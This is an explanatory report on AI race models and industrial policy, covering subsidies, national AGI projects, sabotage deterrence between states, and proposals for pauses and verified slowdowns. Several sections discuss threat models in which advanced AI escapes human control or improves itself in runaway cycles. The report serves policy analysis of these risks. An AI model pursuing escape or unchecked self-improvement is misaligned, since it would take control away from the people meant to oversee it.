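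## What race models and safety strategies assume about governments

A government that wants independence can accept a national model that is a year behind the best. People who worry that advanced AI could escape human control care much more about who is ahead and by how much, because they expect developers in a close race to cut corners on safety. Several have proposed strategies in which governments lengthen a lead, merge developers or stop them. These strategies work only if governments can influence the pace of AI that much.

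### The race model step by step

Later papers on AI races often build on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ that stands for its skill and resources. It then chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

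Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. With e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and with e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. µ determines how much skill matters compared with taking risks. If µ is 0.1, a team can overtake any rival by setting its safety just over 0.1 below the rival's. If µ is 10, a team that drops every precaution will still usually lose to a more skilled team.

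Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own. In one example, two teams know each other's capability, the leader is 0.2 ahead, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the follower can win only by choosing a level just below 0.2, for a payoff of about 0.2. Losing gives it 0.4 × (1 − 0.5), also 0.2, so it has no reason to lower its safety to win. If the leader chose 0.5, the follower could win with a payoff of just under 0.3, more than the 0.25 it would get by losing. The leader's equilibrium safety is therefore its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

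Teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, all choose a safety level of µ/(e × n), where n is the number of teams. Cutting safety slightly raises a team's chance of winning, but it also adds risk in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway, and the two effects balance at this level. If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risks than stronger ones. The formulas give these probabilities of disaster when µ = 1:

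| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, more teams and more enmity between them generally make a disaster more likely. They were surprised to find that information about rivals' capabilities does too, because knowing that a rival is close behind gives a team another reason to take risks. Extra teams can lower the risk slightly if capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took large risks.

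The model has a single prize and a single round, and only the winner can cause a disaster, so its percentages are not estimates of real danger. The model is more useful for showing whether a change raises or lowers the risk.

### Where industrial policy enters

The model doesn't include governments, but industrial policy can change its inputs, such as the number of teams. Creating a national champion may add a team, while merging a country's developers removes some. The total number of teams matters less than how many are close to the leader. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on human-level AI in 37 countries. Nearly all of them were too far behind to put pressure on the leader.

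Subsidies change the gap between teams. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%. A subsidy that moves the follower up by 0.1 raises the risk to 80%, while giving the same subsidy to the leader instead lowers it to 40%. Political speeches can change the enmity. If ministers on both sides describe AI as a contest for survival and enmity rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety falls to 0.25 even though the lead stays the same.

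*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) includes the subsidy in its model. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety, and better performance can make safety harder to achieve. When this effect is strong, making compute cheaper for every developer is dangerous. In one version of the model, safety and performance each grow with the square root of the compute spent on them. If safety is also inversely proportional to the square of performance, doubling both kinds of compute raises performance by about 40% and lowers a developer's odds of avoiding a disaster by about 30%.

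A subsidy to one developer can make AI development safer or more dangerous. A modest one may make its rivals cut corners on safety to keep up. An enormous one leaves rivals no hope of winning, so the favoured developer can win easily and spend the rest on safety. Jensen and colleagues also find that when safety and performance conflict strongly, bringing a weaker developer closer to a stronger one starts a race to the bottom. In that case a moderate subsidy does less harm if it goes to the stronger developer, and giving none may be best. They found these patterns by solving their model for many settings and did not prove them in general. The benefit of an enormous subsidy also disappears if developers value better AI for its own sake, since the winner would then keep working to improve performance.

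Most public programmes outside the United States are small and help followers, which is the most worrying kind of subsidy under the model. One experiment points the same way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe development and a faster, better-paid, unsafe kind. Unsafe choices built up a private risk, capped at 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The results suggest that fear of falling behind, the opponent's behaviour, early habits and people's general attitude to risk drove unsafe choices. The participants were playing a game, so the experiment is weak evidence about companies with boards and lawyers.

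### Strategies that need a strong state

In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the US government would take over the most advanced AI work. The chapter *IV. The Project* predicts some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most work that people do. He wrote that "no startup can handle superintelligence", meaning AI far better than people at almost everything. *AGI as National Security*, a reader's summary of his argument, describes companies merging "voluntarily" into the national effort while Congress appropriates trillions of dollars. A lead of years, not months, would then provide time to make the technology safe.

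This is the best-known version of a common strategy of keeping an American lead and using it to improve safety. It assumes that the government can create a lead much longer than today's, protect it from theft, and make the leading developers slow down when necessary. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique on an online forum, argues that he barely considered a pause, was too pessimistic about cooperation with other countries, and was too optimistic that such a project would avoid nuclear war.

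Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) start from that last objection in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that China would not stand by while an American project gave the United States lasting dominance. A state that feared a rival's project could steal its plans, bribe insiders, corrupt a training run, attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, or, as a last resort, bomb it. Building data centres underground would not help much, because it can take three to five times as long. Since every power could sabotage every other's project, none would dare to try for a monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

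Their plan requires states to be able to slow each other down, but it doesn't require any state to be good at speeding up. It also needs governments to notice a dangerous project in time and to distinguish it from a data centre that serves ordinary customers. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections for this, and clear rules about which attack would follow which provocation. They reject a voluntary halt to AI development because armies want the abilities that would trigger it, and because a treaty without verification would have no force.

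*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the main assumptions of people who favor racing but concludes that governments should not race. Suppose that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. Rivals would then have a strong reason to attack an American project or steal from it. That advantage would also require the technology to improve extremely fast, which is when developers are most likely to lose control of it. Even a successful project would put enormous power in the hands of the few people in charge of the system.

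They compare the situation to a trust dilemma. If both states hold back, each gets 10 points, and if both race, each gets 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and the other gets 0. Each state therefore prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. If a state thinks the other will race with probability p, holding back gives it an expected 10(1 − p) points and racing gives it 2(1 − p) + p. It should therefore hold back unless p is above about 89%.

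The result depends heavily on these numbers, which are only illustrative. A government that expected to keep control of its superintelligence would value winning alone at more than 10. Both sides would then do better by racing, whatever the other did, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), describe this as the central belief of people who favour racing, but argue that those people overestimate the gains and that when one country races, others become more likely to race too.

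*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research and tries to win "twin arms races" against China and its American rivals. The scenario has two endings. In the hopeful one, as TBPN Digest (2025) summarises it, the United States pools its compute and brings outside overseers into OpenBrain, which switches to a kind of model whose reasoning people can read. China's AI is less capable by then, so the US government has enough of a lead to do this. This ending assumes that officials can merge rival companies' resources within months and use the extra time well.

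Progress was at first slower than the scenario predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated it at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later at about 75%. In November 2026 METR, an independent research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was helping with the research. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved their forecasts earlier. Barring a deliberate slowdown, all of them now think it likely that AI will replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. Previously, even the most bullish of them gave only a 50% chance of this before 2029. They also see a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

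If Lifland and colleagues are right that the race will end in 2027, most industrial policy is too slow to matter. New chip factories and Europe's gigafactories would open too late to affect the outcome. The group calls for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement between governments, not for faster American progress.

The same group had already described such an agreement in July in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a plan in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the two countries would agree to a "verified slowdown", with several companies in several countries developing AI slowly. According to a summary by Rodriguez and Cox, the deal would ban runaway cycles in which AI improves itself. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest alone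 could bring countries to a moratorium. All of these proposals require governments to limit their own companies and check what the other side is doing.

### Whether states can add many months

Ordinary programmes would gain far less than the lead of years that Aschenbrenner wanted. Direct American federal spending on AI would bring the frontier forward by days, and faster permits by three weeks or, in a very favourable case, about four months. Only pooling private compute or a project on the scale of Apollo would produce a comparable gain. Epoch AI estimated that the first would gain about a year and the second two years.

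The calculations so far assumed that compute converts into progress at a steady rate. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the period when this may stop being true. It starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In his model, developers working at full speed complete this period in 18 months, and quadrupling their research compute doubles the pace because extra chips have diminishing returns.

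By Gan's formula, 10% more research compute throughout the 18-month period would shorten it by about half a month, and doubling the compute would shorten it to a little over 14 months. A government would need about seven times the compute to finish in nine months. The 18-month figure comes from a scenario, not data, so these numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that public money would save even less time when the race is most dangerous.

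### Whether the gain stays at home

A government that pays for faster progress also speeds up its rivals. Public research spending in one country raises private research in others, and companies publish some of their methods. This undermines a plan that depends on being ahead, but does no harm if the aim is to bring the technology forward.

Theft could spread technology faster than ordinary spillovers. Katzke and Futerman note that even the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union. A thief who copies a trained model's parameters gets the result of the training run without paying for it. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for an AI that outperforms human researchers, and perhaps the model too. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) adds that American data centres depend on Chinese factories for key components, many of which an adversary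 could tamper with.

Better security would help, but Katzke and Futerman expect that cutting a project off from the internet and watching its staff closely would raise costs and deter some of the best researchers. Gathering everything in one place would also make the project an easier target. They see a dilemma for a project meant to win, since rivals will keep up if they can steal its work and may attack if they can't.

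Secrecy harms safety in another way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that racing encourages secrecy. A public that doesn't know what a project is doing cannot debate its risks, and outside researchers would find it harder to spot mistakes. However, Armstrong and colleagues found that teams behave more safely when they know less about each other, so secrecy can also improve safety.

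### Whether the rivals are in the same race

Chinese policy has recently emphasized using AI more than leading in it, although Beijing has not given up on frontier AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, calls the idea of a race with China to superintelligence "the most dangerous fiction". He argues that American companies and officials described such a race with little evidence that the Chinese government was taking part. The story helps firms that want subsidies or fewer rules. It could also come true if Chinese leaders read American speeches and conclude that they have to compete.

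Katzke and Futerman illustrate the trust dilemma with an imagined American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America does not. This government goes ahead, but it would hold back if it thought the chance of China building it was 5%. An exaggerated belief about a rival could therefore start a race that neither side wanted, and an industrial policy announced as a bid for dominance could give the rival the same belief.

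Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that being first matters as much as race strategists think. In his history of industrial revolutions, the countries that gained the most power were those that spread a general-purpose technology through their whole economy. The United States overtook Britain because it trained many mechanical engineers and used precision machinery widely, while Germany led in the more prestigious chemical industry. If AI follows this pattern, the country that uses it best will gain the most power even if its models are months behind the frontier, and an American lead in models will give only modest protection.

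Katzke and Futerman draw on Ding's work with Allan Dafoe to argue that if AI improves gradually, its benefits will cross borders and a country can stay competitive without leading. A decisive military advantage therefore requires a sudden jump. The history Ding studies is a poor guide to such a jump, because no past technology improved itself. So anyone who expects the very fast progress that Lifland and colleagues forecast has reason to give Ding's argument less weight, at least about military power.

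Some evidence also suggests that Beijing's view is changing. For example, its national AI fund bought shares in Moonshot and DeepSeek in 2026. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on American strategy, argues that whether China races will depend partly on how fast its leaders think AI is progressing and how hard they think it is to catch up. The assumption that rivals are in the same race may therefore have been mostly wrong in 2024 but be closer to true by 2027.

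### What a two-month policy does to the lead

Suppose the leading American developers plan to use their lead over China to slow down and test their models properly. Chinese models trail by about four months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, so the table starts with leads of four and nine months.

An American policy first moves American developers forward by two months. This is a generous assumption, because the earlier formula gives only 0.7 to 1.2 months for 10% more compute. Half of that gain then reaches Chinese developers through published methods, staff who change jobs, or theft. Chinese support for domestic chips then frees a Chinese developer's Nvidia chips for training, which could move that developer forward by about four months.

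| | Lead on public tests (months) | Lead on private tests (months) |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4 | 9 |
| After the American policy | 6 | 11 |
| After half of the gain reaches China | 5 | 10 |
| After Chinese support for domestic chips | 1 | 6 |

The sizes of these steps are assumptions, but subsidies generally tend to shrink leads because the same number of chips matters more to a smaller developer. If training compute grows fivefold a year, 100,000 extra chips would move a developer that already has 1.7 million forward by about 13 days, and one that has 100,000 forward by more than five months. The lead therefore gets shorter if both governments give their developers the same number of chips. Followers may gain less than this in practice, because they also lack ideas and experienced staff.

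In the race model, the leader's safety is proportional to its lead. Whatever the level of enmity between competitors, shortening the lead from nine months to six would therefore lower safety by a third, and shortening it from four months to one would lower safety by three quarters.

Even an unchanged national lead is hard to use for safety testing, because an American developer's nearest competitor is usually another American developer. If one company stops for four months to test its model, a domestic rival can pass it long before a Chinese one does. Gan finds that when one company slows to the pace that would be best for all of them together, the others slow only part of the way. Using the lead this way therefore requires a government that can make every American developer slow down at once, which is a different power from subsidising them.

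### Why slowing may be easier than speeding up

Defenders of these strategies can reply that subsidies are the wrong test. In an emergency, a government could merge the developers' compute, which would lengthen the lead by more than any subsidy and also end the race between American companies. Jensen and colleagues found this kind of very large advantage for one developer to be safe. But the merged project would also be the most attractive to steal from and, if Hendrycks and colleagues are right, the most likely to provoke sabotage.

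Gan's model suggests that developers could slow down without merging if they all published their findings immediately. None could then get ahead, so speed would bring no advantage. Each would also face the full danger of its own discoveries, because those would advance everyone's models. Developers would therefore choose the pace they would have agreed on together. In practice, companies publish late and keep much to themselves, and Gan notes that published findings would also reach foreign rivals. Still, a rule like Korea's, which requires contestants to release their models, may do more to slow a race than a subsidy without conditions.

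Governments can also withhold chips. Moonshot expects to take twice as long between major releases if it loses all access to Nvidia chips abroad, and no American subsidy would create a comparable gap. At home, the US government has blocked a finished model, Mythos, and put pressure on a developer. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to compel Anthropic to allow unrestricted military use of its Claude models, according to ExoBrain (2026). It also threatened to label the company a supply chain risk.

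Governments can slow AI development more easily than they can speed it up, mainly for practical reasons. Speeding it up takes chips, power and researchers that mostly do not exist yet, while slowing it takes a rule, and the chips can go on serving customers. Slowing also takes a somewhat smaller change in research compute. In Gan's model, shortening the 18 months by nine takes about seven times as much compute, while lengthening them by nine means cutting it to roughly a quarter.

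In Gan's main comparison, which is much more extreme, three racing developers finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure he takes from the AI Futures Project as an illustration. A common rule chosen to suit all three would lengthen this to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. But his formula implies that each company would have to cut its capability research from half of its compute to less than 0.1%, and no government has tried anything like this.

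Current policy does not limit the speed of AI development. In September 2026 six leading American AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties. Gan expects it will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much from going faster. In his model, making every developer devote a quarter of its compute to safety would lower the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to about 54%.

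Slowing down is not automatically safer either. In Gan's model, delay helps because researchers keep learning how to make AI safe in the meantime. If they learned nothing, a slower race would only prolong the time people live with dangerous systems. The benefit also depends on what the government slows. The block on Mythos applied to a finished model, so it gave safety researchers much less time than a limit on training would.

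If the United States slows down alone, it uses up its lead, which is now four to ten months. To gain more time, it needs China to slow down too. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a treaty would hold without the threat of force. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful. They argue that a superintelligence project would look different from ordinary commercial AI and would not be essential to the economy, and that inspections have tended to succeed for weapons with those two traits. Their argument is harder to believe now than in 2024, because leading companies use the same data centres to serve customers and to train their next models, so inspectors would have to know what the chips were doing as well as where they were.

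The political obstacles may be larger than the technical ones. Semafor reported that people who want faster progress immediately dismissed the AI Futures Project's proposal for a pause. Governments that have promised their voters leadership in AI would have to explain why they were holding back their own national champions. A limit on training would also mean that their subsidies spread existing AI instead of advancing the frontier, because developers would use extra chips to serve more customers rather than for larger training runs.
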